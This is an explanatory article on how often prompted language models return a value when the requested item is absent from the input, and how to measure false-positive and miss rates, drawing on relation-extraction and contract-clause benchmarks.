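# Why prompted language models rarely return an empty answer in zero-shot extraction, and how to measure it

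## What an empty answer is and when it is the right one

Information extraction means picking specified facts out of ordinary text and putting them in a form a program can use, such as a spreadsheet column. Engineers used to build a separate system for each kind of fact, but now they often give the text to a general-purpose language model with a one-line request. When the text does not contain the requested fact, the correct output is no value, but language models often return a value anyway.

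A manager sends an email on 3 March 2026. The body reads, in full, "Could you look over the attached budget and tell me whether the travel figures seem right?" A program passes the email to a model with the prompt "Extract the deadline". The model might return null, the usual marker in computing for "no value". It might return 3 March 2026, which is in the email's header but is only the date the email was sent. Or it might return 13 March 2026, which appears nowhere in the email.

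The only right answer is null, which is an *empty answer*, an output indicating that the requested item is not in the input. An empty list, the word "none" or a plain sentence would do as well. The email is an *absent-item input* because it lacks the requested item. The header date is *copied filler*, a wrong answer that comes from the input but is not the kind of item requested, and 13 March is *invented filler*, which has no source in the input. A program can catch invented filler by searching the email for the returned value, but copied filler passes that search. *Padding to k* (Barali and Paudel, 2026) gives a real example in which the model Qwen3.5-9B was prompted to list all the requests in an email that contained one, using an output format that asked for at least three. It returned the request, a neighbouring sentence that asks for nothing, and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan". *Don't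 fight your LLM, redirect it*, a developer's post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar case in which a model was asked to list the API definitions (the points where other software can connect) in program files that had none. It returned places where the code tested or called an API.

### The parts of an extraction request

The deadline prompt is *zero-shot*, meaning it describes the task but gives no worked examples. A few-shot prompt would add some emails with their correct answers, perhaps including one whose answer is null. Without examples, the model can rely only on the wording of the request and its training.

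A language model is first trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. *Instruction tuning* trains it further on requests paired with good responses, which is why it responds to "Extract the deadline" by extracting something instead of continuing the email.

Researchers score the output against a *gold label*, the answer that human annotators recorded as correct. For the budget email, the gold label is empty. If the manager had written "ideally before the board meets", one annotator might have recorded a deadline and another might not, and published labels do contain disputable decisions like this. Barali and Paudel cleaned existing human annotations of 558 documents under written counting rules, which left the number of items unchanged in 76% of the documents. Each of them then counted the items in 40 documents without seeing the cleaned lists. One person's counts matched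 the lists on 35 documents and the other's on 38. So some apparent false positives in any benchmark are probably items that the annotators overlooked, or excluded under a rule that the model was not given.

Programs usually need the answer in JSON, a text format made of named fields and their values. A *schema* is a machine-readable description of the output's required fields and the type of value each may hold. A developer can paste the schema into the prompt, but the model may still depart from it. *Constrained decoding* prevents this by ruling out, at every step, the tokens that would break the schema, so the model can choose only from the rest. If the schema allows only a date in the deadline field, the model can return neither null nor a sentence explaining that there is no deadline.

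### Four outcomes and two rates

Suppose a model processes 100 emails, 40 of which contain a deadline. The *prevalence*, which is the share of inputs that contain the item, is 40%. Each email has one of four outcomes, depending on whether it contains a deadline and whether the model's answer is empty.

| | Model returns a value | Model returns an empty answer |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline present (40 emails) | 38: value returned, right or wrong | 2: miss |
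| Deadline absent (60 emails) | 15: false positive | 45: correct empty answer |

The *false-positive rate* is the share of inputs without the item for which the model returns a value, here 15 of 60, or 25%. The *miss rate* is the share of inputs containing the item for which the model returns an empty answer, here 2 of 40, or 5%. Neither rate includes wrong values for items that are present. If 4 of the 38 dates returned for emails containing a deadline are meeting dates instead, those errors need a separate count.

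The scheme is older than language models. *MUC-5 Evaluation Metrics*, by Chinchor and Sundheim, describes the scoring for the Fifth Message Understanding Conference, a 1993 evaluation that compared the output of extraction systems with an answer key written by people. If the system gave a value where the key was blank, the value counted as "spurious". A blank where the key had a value counted as "missing", and a blank in both counted as "noncommittal". A value that didn't match the one in the key counted as "incorrect".

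Chinchor and Sundheim left the noncommittal cases out of their error measures because, they argued, a blank can reflect either knowledge that nothing is there or a lack of knowledge. They calculated that counting such blanks as correct would have changed the rankings of all 17 systems on a test from the previous conference, with the largest changes for immature systems that left nearly everything blank. Immature systems of that period more often produced too little than too much, the opposite of the failure in the budget email. Giving credit for empty answers is safe only if the test also includes inputs where an empty answer is wrong.

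Their sample score report also shows how much the error rate depends on the denominator. For the field giving a company's nationality, it lists 101 spurious fills and 509 cases where both key and system were blank. Dividing the spurious fills by all the blanks in the key gives a false-positive rate of about 17%, which is the share of blanks that the system wrongly filled. (This is approximate because some of the spurious fills belong to whole companies that the key did not list.) The conference's own measure, "overgeneration", is the share of the system's fills that were spurious, which is 101 out of 212, or 48%.

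The gap between them depends on prevalence. In the table above, 15 of the 53 returned dates, or 28%, belong to emails with no deadline. If the same model, with the same two rates, processed 1,000 emails of which only 100 contained a deadline, it would return 95 dates for those 100 and 225 for the other 900. False positives would then make up 70% of the returned dates.

### Null, no output and refusal

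An output with no characters is usually a fault. The software may have cut the model off, or the decoder may have been incompatible with the schema. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested models on forms whose questions the input could not answer. Under constrained decoding, one model, Gemma 4 e4B, produced nothing in 35 of 40 trials. It also produced nothing on control inputs that did contain the answer, so Usman attributed the blanks to a technical incompatibility rather than caution and excluded the model from that comparison.

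An explicit null is a deliberate value. The JSON Schema documentation page *null* states that null is not equivalent to something being absent, and a field declared as null does not accept zero, "false" or an empty string. In *Optional vs null*, the software company dottxt defines a missing field as "we didn't ask" or "not applicable", and a null field as "we asked, but the answer is unknown". For the budget email, null is more informative than a missing field because it records that the model looked for a deadline.

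When Usman gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a form with no room for an empty answer, the model responded in all 40 trials with a prose explanation of why it could not fill in the fields honestly. These replies meant the same thing as an empty answer, but a program expecting JSON would treat them as errors, so a scorer has to decide beforehand whether to interpret them. A safety refusal is different, because "I can't help with that" doesn't indicate whether the email contains a deadline. OpenAI's developer guide, *Structured Outputs*, describes a separate "refusal" field that keeps such replies apart from the data.

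How easily a model can give an empty answer depends on the request. "Extract the deadline" doesn't mention that the deadline may be missing. The model can still answer "none", but it has to come up with that response itself. Adding "return null if the email states no deadline" gives the model a *null option*, an explicit way to give an empty answer. The output format can also rule out an empty answer, for example when a schema's deadline field accepts only dates.

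Developers can end up at that extreme without meaning to. OpenAI's tool requires every field to be marked "required", which means only that the field must appear. A developer who wants to allow null has to add it to the field's permitted types. The opening example in OpenAI's guide, which extracts an event's name, date and participants, declares the date as text and does not add null. A text field can at least hold the words "not stated", but a number field cannot, and a fixed list of choices can do so only if it includes such an option. The guide warns that input unrelated to the schema can lead to made-up values and suggests telling the model to return empty fields in that case. Lists can have the same problem. Barali and Paudel examined 9,542 schemas in real use and found that 7.7% required at least one entry in a list of texts or objects, which a document with no such items cannot truthfully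 provide.

Barali and Paudel decided before running their experiment that when the instruction and the schema conflict, a correct output follows the instruction, so filler is an error even if the format requires it. They reason that the instruction concerns the document being processed, whereas somebody wrote the schema for a whole pipeline before seeing any document. They add that if the schema took precedence, any filler would count as correct, including invented entries. That seems right for extraction, where the user wants to know what the text contains, but it means that whoever wrote the schema is partly to blame for the filler.

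### What the request presupposes

"Extract the deadline" also differs from "Extract the deadline, if any" in assuming that a deadline exists. Loftus (1975), in *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, defines a presupposition as a condition that must hold for a question to be appropriate in its context. The word "the" commonly introduces one. *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (2021) adopts the philosopher P. F. Strawson's view that a phrase such as "the deadline" presupposes that there is a deadline and that there is only one in the context.

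A question that presupposes something false has no direct answer. *CREPE* (2022), a benchmark of such questions from an online forum, follows the linguistic literature in treating a denial of the presupposition as the appropriate reply. For the budget email, that reply would be "the email sets no deadline", which tells the user more than "unanswerable" would. An extraction form seldom has room for such a sentence, so the model has to return null instead.

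People do respond to the wording. Loftus describes an experiment in which 100 students watched a short film of a car accident and then filled in a questionnaire. Half read questions of the form "Did you see a broken headlight?" and the other half "Did you see the broken headlight?" Those who read "the" were more likely to report seeing the object, whether or not it was in the film. The parallel with extraction is loose, since a witness relies on memory and a model has the whole email in its input.

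No published study appears to have varied this wording alone in an extraction task with language models, so whether the presupposition explains filler remains untested. Studies of prompt wording tend to vary other things. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026), for instance, compares a prose prompt, a prompt that asks for supporting quotations first, and a questionnaire on the same clinical notes. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) does vary the phrases that carry a presupposition, but it uses misinformation about politicians rather than items missing from a text.

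The nearest evidence comes from *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), which tested models on more than 60,000 concepts that do not exist, such as "entermolecule chemistry". Some questions left existence open ("Does the term actually exist?") and others assumed it ("What does it mean?"). Across six models, 16.2% of responses to the existence questions treated the concept as real, compared with 33.4% of responses to the questions about meaning. This difference is consistent with the presupposition account, but the two questions also ask for different things, so the gap cannot be attributed to the presupposition alone. Some results also show the opposite pattern. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 14% of invented terms when asked whether they exist and only 1% when asked when they originated. A proper test would also have to keep the null option the same in both prompts, because adding "if any" removes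 the assumption that an answer exists and also hints that an empty answer is allowed.

### When errors amount to a tendency

Any extractor produces some false positives. When emails mention timing vaguely, a model that cannot tell whether they contain a deadline will sometimes return a date where there is no deadline and sometimes miss a real one. A *non-empty-output tendency* is specifically a bias towards returning some value when the input does not contain the requested item. It shows up as a false-positive rate higher than the model's ability to detect the item would predict. Psychologists make the same distinction between *sensitivity*, how well an observer tells presence from absence, and *response bias*, how readily the observer answers "present" at a given level of evidence.

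The model produced 15 dates for the 60 emails without a deadline. If the same model, asked in a separate prompt whether each email states a deadline, correctly answers "no" for 57 of them, then poor detection accounts for about 3 of the false positives and leaves about 12 unexplained. This comparison holds only if the model also answers "yes" for nearly all of the 40 emails that do have a deadline, since a model that always answered "no" would also be right about all of the other 60.

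Usman's experiment comes close to this comparison, although it asked for a summary of public reaction rather than an item to extract. The input was a social-media post with counts of likes and replies but no reply text. GPT-5.5 made up a reaction in 2% of trials when it answered in prose, and in every trial when it had to fill in a form with required fields and no null option. When the form offered a null option, GPT-5.5 took it every time, so the results do not suggest that it fills every gap regardless of the format. The input and question were the same throughout, so a failure to detect the missing replies cannot explain the jump. The much smaller Qwen3.5 2B made up a reaction in every trial, even in prose, and that result alone does not show whether it missed the absence of replies or detected it and answered anyway.

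Models can also lean toward declining. Jung and Gonen found that the models that most often declined to describe invented concepts also tended to decline more often on common, real ones. These models' good results on invented concepts may therefore come partly from a general tendency to decline. In extraction, the same tendency would lower the false-positive rate and raise the miss rate.

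## Benchmarks of relation extraction, where the right label is often "no relation"

Researchers first measured models' tendency to return non-empty answers on a large scale in *relation extraction*, where the model receives a sentence, two things named in it, and a list of possible relations. The model has to choose the relation that the sentence expresses between the two things, or answer that there is none. For example, in the sentence "Ana Ruiz, who was born in Lima, teaches botany in Pisa", the right answer is "place of birth" for Ruiz and Lima, and "no relation" for Lima and botany.

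In relation extraction, the model picks a label for a pair of entities instead of returning a piece of text. In TACRED, a widely used collection of news and web sentences, 79.4% of the pairs have no relation from the list, so the benchmark supplies thousands of inputs for which the correct answer is empty. Studies call this answer "none", "NULL" or "no relation", and most prompts include it as an option.

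### GPT-3 and the "none" label

*Thinking about GPT-3 In-Context Learning for Biomedical IE?* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, McNeal and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, on biomedical texts. In one dataset, each sentence mentions two drugs, and the model has to choose one of four kinds of interaction or "none". The prompts were few-shot, with up to five correctly labelled sentences that a program picked from a pool of 100 for their similarity to the test sentence. GPT-3 rarely answered "none", and 9.6% of the interactions it returned were correct, a measure called *precision*. RoBERTa-large, a far smaller model that the researchers fine-tuned (trained further) on the same 100 sentences, reached a precision of 25.5%.

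The pool contained equal numbers of all five labels, whereas about 83% of the pairs in the full dataset are labeled "none". The demonstrations therefore gave GPT-3 no indication that "none" would usually be right. But GPT-3 also rarely predicted "none" on the pool, where one pair in five had that label, so the mismatch can't be the only cause.

The researchers also hid parts of some sentences to see which words an answer depended on. One sentence lists several drugs as examples of strong inhibitors of an enzyme and adds that they "would be expected to behave similarly". Asked about two of these drugs, GPT-3 returned a type of interaction, based on the words "expected to behave similarly". RoBERTa correctly answered "none", based on the words that introduce the list. This is only one example, but it suggests that "none" is hard because the model has to work out from the sentence's structure,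 without a phrase that signals it, that the two drugs are only listed together.

*GPT-3 Powered Information Extraction for Building Robust Knowledge Bases* (Roy Choudhury and Dey, 2024) reports the same weakness. Its tables repeat the 2022 numbers, with the precision misprinted as 99.6%, so they aren't a second measurement.

One possible remedy is to show the model more demonstrations whose correct answer is empty. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues tested this on a different task, listing the diseases mentioned in a sentence. They began with two demonstrations, one with a disease and one without, and recorded the probability that GPT-3 assigned to an empty answer. It averaged 19.4% for sentences without a disease and 15.8% for sentences with one. Adding another demonstration without a disease raised these averages to 49.1% and 40.9%. Empty answers became much more likely whether or not they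 were right, and the gap between the two kinds of sentence grew only from 3.6 to 8.2 percentage points. The extra demonstration mostly changed GPT-3's response bias and had little effect on its sensitivity.

Empty demonstrations can also make a model return too little. In the main disease test, GPT-3 found only 35.0% of the diseases, but it found 59.3% after the researchers removed every sentence without a disease from the dataset. This figure counts only diseases that are present, so removing test sentences without a disease could not change it, and the improvement almost certainly came from removing the empty demonstrations from the prompts. GPT-3 had the opposite problem with drug interactions, where it answered "none" too rarely.

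*GPT-RE* (Wan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) found the first of these errors outside biomedicine and called it "overpredicting". It tested text-davinci-003, a later, instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, again with demonstrations. On SemEval, a general collection in which 17.4% of the pairs are NULL, the model scored an F1 of 70.0 with randomly chosen demonstrations. On SciERC, which covers abstracts of AI papers and is 90.16% NULL, it scored 17.9. F1 combines precision with *recall*, the share of true relations that the model finds.

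Wan and colleagues conclude that a larger share of NULL pairs does more damage. It does lower the score more, but this doesn't mean that the model is more inclined to assign relations to NULL pairs on SciERC. When fewer pairs have a relation, precision falls even if the false-positive rate stays the same.

To fix this, they chose better demonstrations. They fine-tuned a small model on the full training set, including its NULL pairs, and used it to find the training sentences most similar to each test sentence. GPT-3's scores rose to 91.9 on SemEval and 69.0 on SciERC. But the small model alone scored 89.9 and 68.5, so most of the ability to recognise NULL pairs may have come from it. GPT-3 still did worse than the small model on those pairs.

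### A zero-shot count on SciERC

Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) report the clearest zero-shot result in *Hallucination-Resistant Relation Extraction via Dependency-Aware Sentence Simplification and Two-tiered Hierarchical Refinement*. They tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an openly available model from Alibaba, on SciERC. They asked the model which relationship the sentence supports and told it to respond NO-RELATION if none exists. The prompt listed the seven relations by name but did not define them.

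The model answered NO-RELATION for 45 of the 1,475 pairs with no relation and got the other 1,430 wrong, a false-positive rate of 96.9%. It never gave that answer for the 980 pairs with a relation, so its miss rate was zero. All 45 of its empty answers were therefore correct, which would be very unlikely if it had given them at random. The model has some ability to detect that a relation is absent, but it very rarely gives the empty answer.

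Yang and colleagues first ran the test on only the 980 related pairs, leaving NO-RELATION off the list, and then on all the pairs. The totals below are sums of their counts for each relation.

| | Related pairs only | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs tested | 980 | 2,455 |
| Listed relations returned | 937 | 2,332 |
| Correct relations | 361 | 377 |
| Precision | 38.5% | 16.2% |
| Recall | 36.8% | 38.5% |

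The model found about as many true relations in both runs, but precision fell by more than half because the unrelated pairs added nearly 1,400 wrong relations. A benchmark that leaves such pairs out of its scoring would not show this drop. About 60% of the pairs in this test had no relation. Precision would be even lower at the 90.2% share that the same paper reports for SciERC as a whole, so it could also be lower in real use.

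SciERC is one of the worst cases, but the false-positive rate is high on all eight datasets that Yang and colleagues used. The table gives the rates for the same Qwen model with the short prompt, with a long prompt that adds definitions, guidelines and ten demonstrations, and as part of their trained system, DEPTH.

| Dataset | Share of pairs with no relation | Short prompt | Long prompt | DEPTH |
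|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED (news and web) | 79.4% | 55.6% | 28.7% | 3.6% |
| TACREV (TACRED with corrected labels) | 79.4% | 55.7% | 27.7% | 2.6% |
| Re-TACRED (rebuilt TACRED) | 63.2% | 57.9% | 33.6% | 9.7% |
| NYT11 (news) | 64.1% | 100.0% | 92.9% | 13.5% |
| SciERC (computer science) | 90.2% | 97.0% | 68.9% | 12.6% |
| FOBIE (biology) | 73.2% | 99.8% | 52.9% | 2.7% |
| DDI (drug interactions) | 83.0% | 83.8% | 55.6% | 7.6% |
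| SemEval (general) | 17.4% | 95.4% | 68.3% | 11.1% |
| Average | | 80.7% | 53.6% | 7.9% |

The rates for SemEval and SciERC are almost the same with the short prompt, although unrelated pairs are rare in SemEval and very common in SciERC. This supports the view that GPT-3's low score on SciERC had more to do with how common unrelated pairs are there than with a stronger tendency to assign them a relation.

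A larger model helped only a little. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, with about five times as many parameters, still had a false-positive rate of 86.9% on SciERC with the short prompt. All the models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, so their rates should not be applied to 2026 models. The newer GPT-5.5 always chose the null option when Usman's form offered one, but missing reply text is probably easier to notice than the absence of a relation between two terms in a technical sentence.

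DEPTH reduced the average false-positive rate to 7.9%. It first uses a grammar parser to find the chain of words that links the two terms. The model shortens the sentence to that chain and its immediate context. The model, trained with reinforcement learning on data that include unrelated pairs, then labels each pair. Finally, it reviews all the sentence's labels together and corrects those that conflict. On SciERC, removing the shortening step raised the false-positive rate from 12.6% to 21.9%, and removing the final review raised it to 15.1%.

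Yang and colleagues emphasise the false positives, but their figures imply that DEPTH also missed real relations. On SciERC, 79.1% of its NO-RELATION answers were correct. Given the 1,475 unrelated and 980 related pairs, that means it wrongly answered NO-RELATION for roughly 340 related pairs, a miss rate of about 35%, up from zero. With the 72B model, DEPTH's false-positive rate fell to 5.5% and its miss rate to about 13% by the same calculation. A low false-positive rate doesn't require a large language model. TriMF, a specialised relation extractor from 2021, had a rate of 6.2% after ordinary training on labelled examples.

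### Two ways of rewording the question

Other researchers have tried to get better answers without training the model. *Aligning Instruction Tasks Unlocks Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Relation Extractors* (Zhang, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su, 2023) observes that relation extraction makes up less than 0.5% of the tasks in the largest public instruction-tuning collection, whereas question answering makes up around 12–15%. Its method, QA4RE, therefore turns relation extraction into a multiple-choice question. Each option is a full sentence with the two names filled in, such as "Ana Ruiz was born in the city Lima". The empty answer is also a sentence, which says that Ruiz has no known relations to Lima.

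The ordinary prompt already listed "no_relation", so QA4RE changed the form of this option rather than adding it. On TACRED, QA4RE raised the precision of text-davinci-003 from 36.9% to 47.7% and its recall from 68.8% to 78.6%. When Zhang and colleagues scored only whether the model separated related from unrelated pairs, F1 rose from 72.8 to 78.4.

The rewording did not make every model more likely to answer "none". The reported precision and recall imply that text-davinci-003 returned about 1.9 relations for every true one with the ordinary prompt and 1.6 with QA4RE. For Google's Flan-T5 XXL, the ratio rose from 0.9 to 2.0. Its recall rose from 47.9% to 82.9%, but its precision fell from 52.1% to 40.6%. Because QA4RE rewrites all the options, these results can't isolate the effect of writing out "none" as a sentence.

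*Revisiting Large Language Models as Zero-shot Relation Extractors* (Li, Wang and Ke, 2023) presents SumAsk, a method that avoids asking the model for an empty answer. The model first summarises how the sentence relates the two entities. It then turns each candidate relation into a yes/no question and answers the questions from the summary. If every answer is no, the program records "none". If several answers are yes, the program keeps the relation for which the model's output varies least across repeated runs.

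With a March 2023 version of ChatGPT, SumAsk raised the F1 score on TACRED from 31.3 to 79.6. But this score counts "none" as a label like any other, and 78.6% of the test pairs have that label, so a program that always answered "none" would do almost as well. Li and colleagues attribute the high score mainly to the large share of such pairs. Re-TACRED gives better evidence, because always answering "none" would score only about 58 there. SumAsk scored 73.8 on it, compared with 28.0 for the ordinary prompt. When Li and colleagues scored only the actual relations in TACRED, SumAsk reached 57.7, slightly below the 59.4 of QA4RE with text-davinci-003.

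Inferring "none" when a model answers no for every relation works only if the model answers yes for relations that hold. Li and colleagues tested this on 80 relations by asking ChatGPT about pairs that had each relation. It correctly answered yes 97.4% of the time for "voice type" but only 13.0% of the time for "language of work or name", so a true relation of the latter type would often be recorded as "none". Zhang and colleagues had the same problem with a similar design. They used text-davinci-003 to judge separately whether the sentence supported each relation, and their program recorded "none" unless the probability for at least one relation reached 50%. Many true relations fell below the threshold, and the average F1 score over four datasets dropped from 47.6 to 35.0.

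Yang and colleagues compared both methods on their eight datasets and found an average false-positive rate of 48.7% for QA4RE and 41.2% for SumAsk. Both are far below the 80.7% of Qwen with the short prompt, but the methods ran on different OpenAI models, so it isn't clear how much of the difference is due to the wording.

### What "no relation" means

Some of these errors may not come from a reluctance to answer "none". Wan and colleagues attribute some of them to "the confusing definition of NULL". They note that in many NULL pairs the sentence does express a relation, but one that isn't on the list.

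The short prompt that Yang and colleagues used tells the model to answer NO-RELATION if no relationship exists, but the gold label means that none of the seven listed relations applies. In one of their examples, a sentence draws a conclusion about the grammar of English from a certain type of coordination (joining phrases with words like "and"), yet the gold label for "English" and "coordinations" is NO-RELATION. FOBIE is a more extreme case, since the label that Yang and colleagues treat as NO-RELATION there is originally "Not_a_TradeOff". A model may well find some other relationship in such a sentence, so the false-positive rate of 99.8% on FOBIE is hard to interpret.

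For pairs like these, every available answer is literally false, because the two entities are related, but not by any relation on the list. The model is in much the same position as one that has to fill in a form without a null option. This makes its avoidance of NO-RELATION more understandable, but the relation it returns is still wrong, and any database built from the output will contain a false entry.

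Simple labelling mistakes do not seem to be the main cause of false positives, at least on TACRED. TACREV is a version of TACRED with corrected labels, and Re-TACRED is a rebuilt version with revised relation types, yet Qwen's false-positive rate was between 55.6% and 57.9% on all three. These results don't settle how much the unclear definition of "no relation" matters, because even a correctly labelled dataset marks relations outside its list as "no relation".

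Zhang and colleagues added a one-line explanation of every relation to the ordinary prompt, without demonstrations. Across three OpenAI models, F1 on TACRED changed by +0.5, −3.9 and +1.7 points, and precision rose by no more than 0.3 points for any of them. Explaining the relations was evidently not enough. However, they explained the empty label as meaning that the first thing "has no known relations" to the second, which does not resolve the ambiguity.

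The long prompt in the Qwen experiments comes closer to resolving it. It defines all seven SciERC relations, tells the model to rely only on those definitions, and asks for NO-RELATION unless there is a clear indication of a *defined* relation. The false-positive rate on SciERC fell from 97.0% to 68.9%, so more than two thirds of the false positives remained. The prompt also contained ten demonstrations, so the drop can't be attributed to the definitions alone.

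The 72B model improved much more with the long prompt, from 86.9% to 33.4%. But the share of true relations it missed rose from about 1% to about 32%, again estimated from the reported precision. If the prompt had only clarified the label, that share should not have risen so much. Much of the improvement therefore looks like a change in response bias, similar to the effect of the extra empty demonstration on GPT-3.

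Qwen also mislabeled pairs that did have a relation. When every pair had a relation and NO-RELATION was not an option, the 14B model wrongly returned EVALUATE-FOR (the label for a measure used to evaluate something) 248 times, although only 92 pairs had that relation. With the unrelated pairs included, it made this error 851 times. Some of the false positives therefore come from the model overusing one label, which is a different fault from avoiding "none".

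A cleaner test would offer two empty answers, "related in a way that is not on the list" and "not related", and count how many of the 1,430 errors moved to the first. None of these studies did this, so the share of errors caused by the definition of "no relation" is unknown.

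## Contracts, medical reports and product pages that lack the requested item

A contract either has a non-compete clause or it doesn't, so an empty answer has a more definite meaning here than "no relation" does for two terms in a sentence. Before one company buys another, lawyers check the seller's contracts for a standard list of clause types, and a typical contract lacks most of them.

### Clauses that the contract does not contain

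In *ContractEval*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on this task, counting different settings of the same model separately. The contracts come from CUAD, a public collection of commercial contracts in which trained law students, supervised by experienced lawyers, marked 41 types of clause. The test set pairs each of 102 contracts with a question about each clause type. Liu and colleagues report 4,128 pairs, about 70% of which have no relevant clause.

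Each prompt tells the model to act as a junior legal assistant and gives it the whole contract and a question such as "On what date is the contract effective?" The model must return only the sentences that answer the question, or "no related clause" if it finds none.

Liu and colleagues report each model's miss rate, F1, and F2 (a variant of F1 that gives recall more weight). When a pair contains a clause, they count an answer that fully covers the marked clause as a true positive, and an empty, wrong or incomplete answer as a false negative. False positives can therefore come only from pairs without a clause, so the false-positive rate, which they don't report, can be calculated from the other scores.

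1. With P for precision and R for recall, F1 = 2PR/(P + R) and F2 = 5PR/(4P + R).
2. Let q = F2/F1 and r = R/P. Dividing the second formula by the first gives q = 5(1 + r)/(2(4 + r)), and therefore r = (8q − 5)/(5 − 2q).
3. Precision is then P = F1(1 + r)/(2r), and recall is R = rP.
4. Among N pairs, 0.3N have a clause. That gives 0.3N × R true positives and 0.3N × R(1 − P)/P false positives. Dividing the false positives by the 0.7N pairs without a clause gives a false-positive rate of 0.3R(1 − P)/(0.7P).

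For GPT-4.1, F1 is 0.641 and F2 is 0.672, so q is 1.048 and r is 1.167. These give a precision of 59.5% and a recall of 69.4%. In 1,000 pairs, the model would fully cover about 208 of the 300 marked clauses and return text for about 142 of the 700 pairs that have no marked clause, a false-positive rate of 20%.

The table sets the published miss rates beside the calculated figures. Neither of the calculated columns appears in *ContractEval*.

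| Model | Miss rate (published) | False-positive rate (calculated) | Marked clauses fully covered (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0% | 85% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.1% | 49% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.5% | 32% | 62% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.5% | 35% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.1% | 20% | 69% |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking | 11.0% | 14% | 49% |
| Qwen3 14B | 17.4% | 11% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.4% | 20% | 36% |
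| Qwen3 8B | 24.8% | 6% | 41% |

The calculation assumes that Liu and colleagues computed F1 and F2 over all pairs together, as their definitions suggest, rather than averaging over clause types. Rounding in the published scores can move the results by about a point. The 30% share is also approximate. Tekin (2026), in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, counts 4,182 pairs in the same test set (41 clause types for each of 102 contracts), of which 1,244, or 29.7%, have a clause. Using that share lowers the rates by about one point at most.

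All the models received the same instructions, but they erred in opposite directions. In 1,000 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro would return text for about 340 of the 700 without a clause and miss about 3 of the 300 clauses. Qwen3 8B would return text for about 44 of the 700 and miss about 74 of the 300. Offering a null option therefore doesn't determine how often a model uses it. The models also differ in how well they detect clauses. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 8B have the same false-positive rate, but Llama misses three times as many clauses.

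A miss rate can be misleading on its own, because a program that returned the first sentence of every contract would have a miss rate of zero. Liu and colleagues call Gemma 3 4B's miss rate of zero "an impressive result for a smaller open-source model" and take it to mean that the model found relevant content whenever there was any. But the model also returned text for about 85% of the pairs without a clause, and when there was a clause, its answer fully covered it less than a third of the time.

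### Too many empty answers

Liu and colleagues worry more about the opposite error, answering "no related clause" when there is one, which they call "laziness". They conclude that open-source models do this more often than proprietary ones. The concern makes sense in law, where an overlooked clause can do far more harm than an irrelevant paragraph that somebody has to read and discard. A compressed version of Qwen3 8B had the highest miss rate, at 30.6%. But the pattern comes mainly from the Qwen3 models and Llama 3.1 8B, since both Gemma models and one of the two DeepSeek models missed fewer than 5% of the clauses.

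They suggest that the cause is either laziness or low confidence, but both would produce the same output, so the miss rate can't be used to distinguish them. It also doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that a small model may just fail to find one sentence in a long contract. The longest contract in the test has about 300,000 characters. Comparing miss rates on short and long contracts would be a first step towards testing this explanation.

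The Qwen3 models have a "thinking" mode, in which they write out reasoning before they answer. Liu and colleagues report that this mode made the returned text match the marked clauses more closely but usually lowered F1, perhaps because the models overcomplicated a simple task. For the uncompressed Qwen3 8B, however, F1 rose slightly, from 0.530 to 0.540. Its miss rate fell from 24.8% to 11.0%, while its calculated false-positive rate rose from 6% to 14%. In the two compressed versions, the miss rate also fell and the false-positive rate also rose. So thinking made the 8B model more likely to return text, whether or not the contract had the clause. The 14B model's miss rate fell from 17.4% to 11.7%, while its false-positive rate barely changed (11% to 12%). With only one family of models, it's hard to say whether either result is typical.

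The CUAD questions are not a clean test of whether a question's presupposition leads to false positives, because each clause type has only one question. Some questions assume that the item exists ("What is the renewal term after the initial term expires?"), and others leave this open ("Is there a requirement on a party not to disparage the counterparty?"). A difference in false positives between the two kinds of wording could equally come from the clauses.

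### A clause finder with an adjustable threshold

Tekin measured false positives directly on the same 102 contracts, but used a model that takes no prompt, a version of RoBERTa that its developer had fine-tuned on CUAD. RoBERTa is the small model that outperformed GPT-3 on drug interactions. The fine-tuned version gives each candidate passage a score relative to the score for "no answer" and returns every passage above a threshold. For each clause type, Tekin chose a threshold that would recover 90% of the marked passages in 62 other contracts.

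On the test contracts, the system recovered 82.2% of the marked passages. It also returned at least one passage for 1,335 of the 2,938 questions that had no answer, a false-positive rate of 45.4%. Passages returned for these questions made up 64% of its output. The false-positive rate is close to the 49% calculated for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although this system has no instruction tuning that could have taught it to be helpful. A threshold chosen to avoid misses is enough to produce a rate this high.

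Results for individual clause types depend heavily on the threshold. For some types, no threshold reached the 90% target, so Tekin's procedure used the lowest one available. This happened with the non-disparagement clause, and the system returned text for all 95 contracts that lacked it. For source code escrow (an agreement to deposit software code with a third party), the 62 contracts contained no examples, so the system had no threshold and never returned anything. Its false-positive rate for this type was therefore 0%, but it missed the only contract that had such a clause.

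Users of a prompted language model have no comparable setting, though the probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens might serve as one. *The impact of fine tuning in LLaMA on hallucinations* (2025) describes an attempt to use them on legal documents. LLaMA-2 7B, a model from 2023, performed very poorly when the text did not contain the requested information. The researchers then treated an answer as suspect if any of its tokens had a probability below a set minimum. They found that the model could assign high probabilities to a wrong answer, which this filter would let through.

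Tekin also shows that some clause types are poor tests of empty answers. Every test contract names its parties, so a false positive is impossible for that question, and GPT-4.1 mini's F1 of about 0.9 on "Parties" in *ContractEval* doesn't measure whether the model can give an empty answer. For governing law, Tekin's system made no false positives, but only 19 contracts lacked the clause, so its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 17%. Only nine of the 41 clause types have at least 30 contracts with the clause and at least 30 without it.

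### Relevant-looking passages without an answer

The text that a search system passes to a model is often on topic but doesn't contain what the user wants. Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *ACL-Verbatim* with 20 queries about language technology research. For each query, they retrieved five passages from published papers and marked any text that would help answer it. Of the 100 passages, 53 contained no such text. The systems had to copy evidence word for word, so any wrong text they returned should be irrelevant text copied from the passages.

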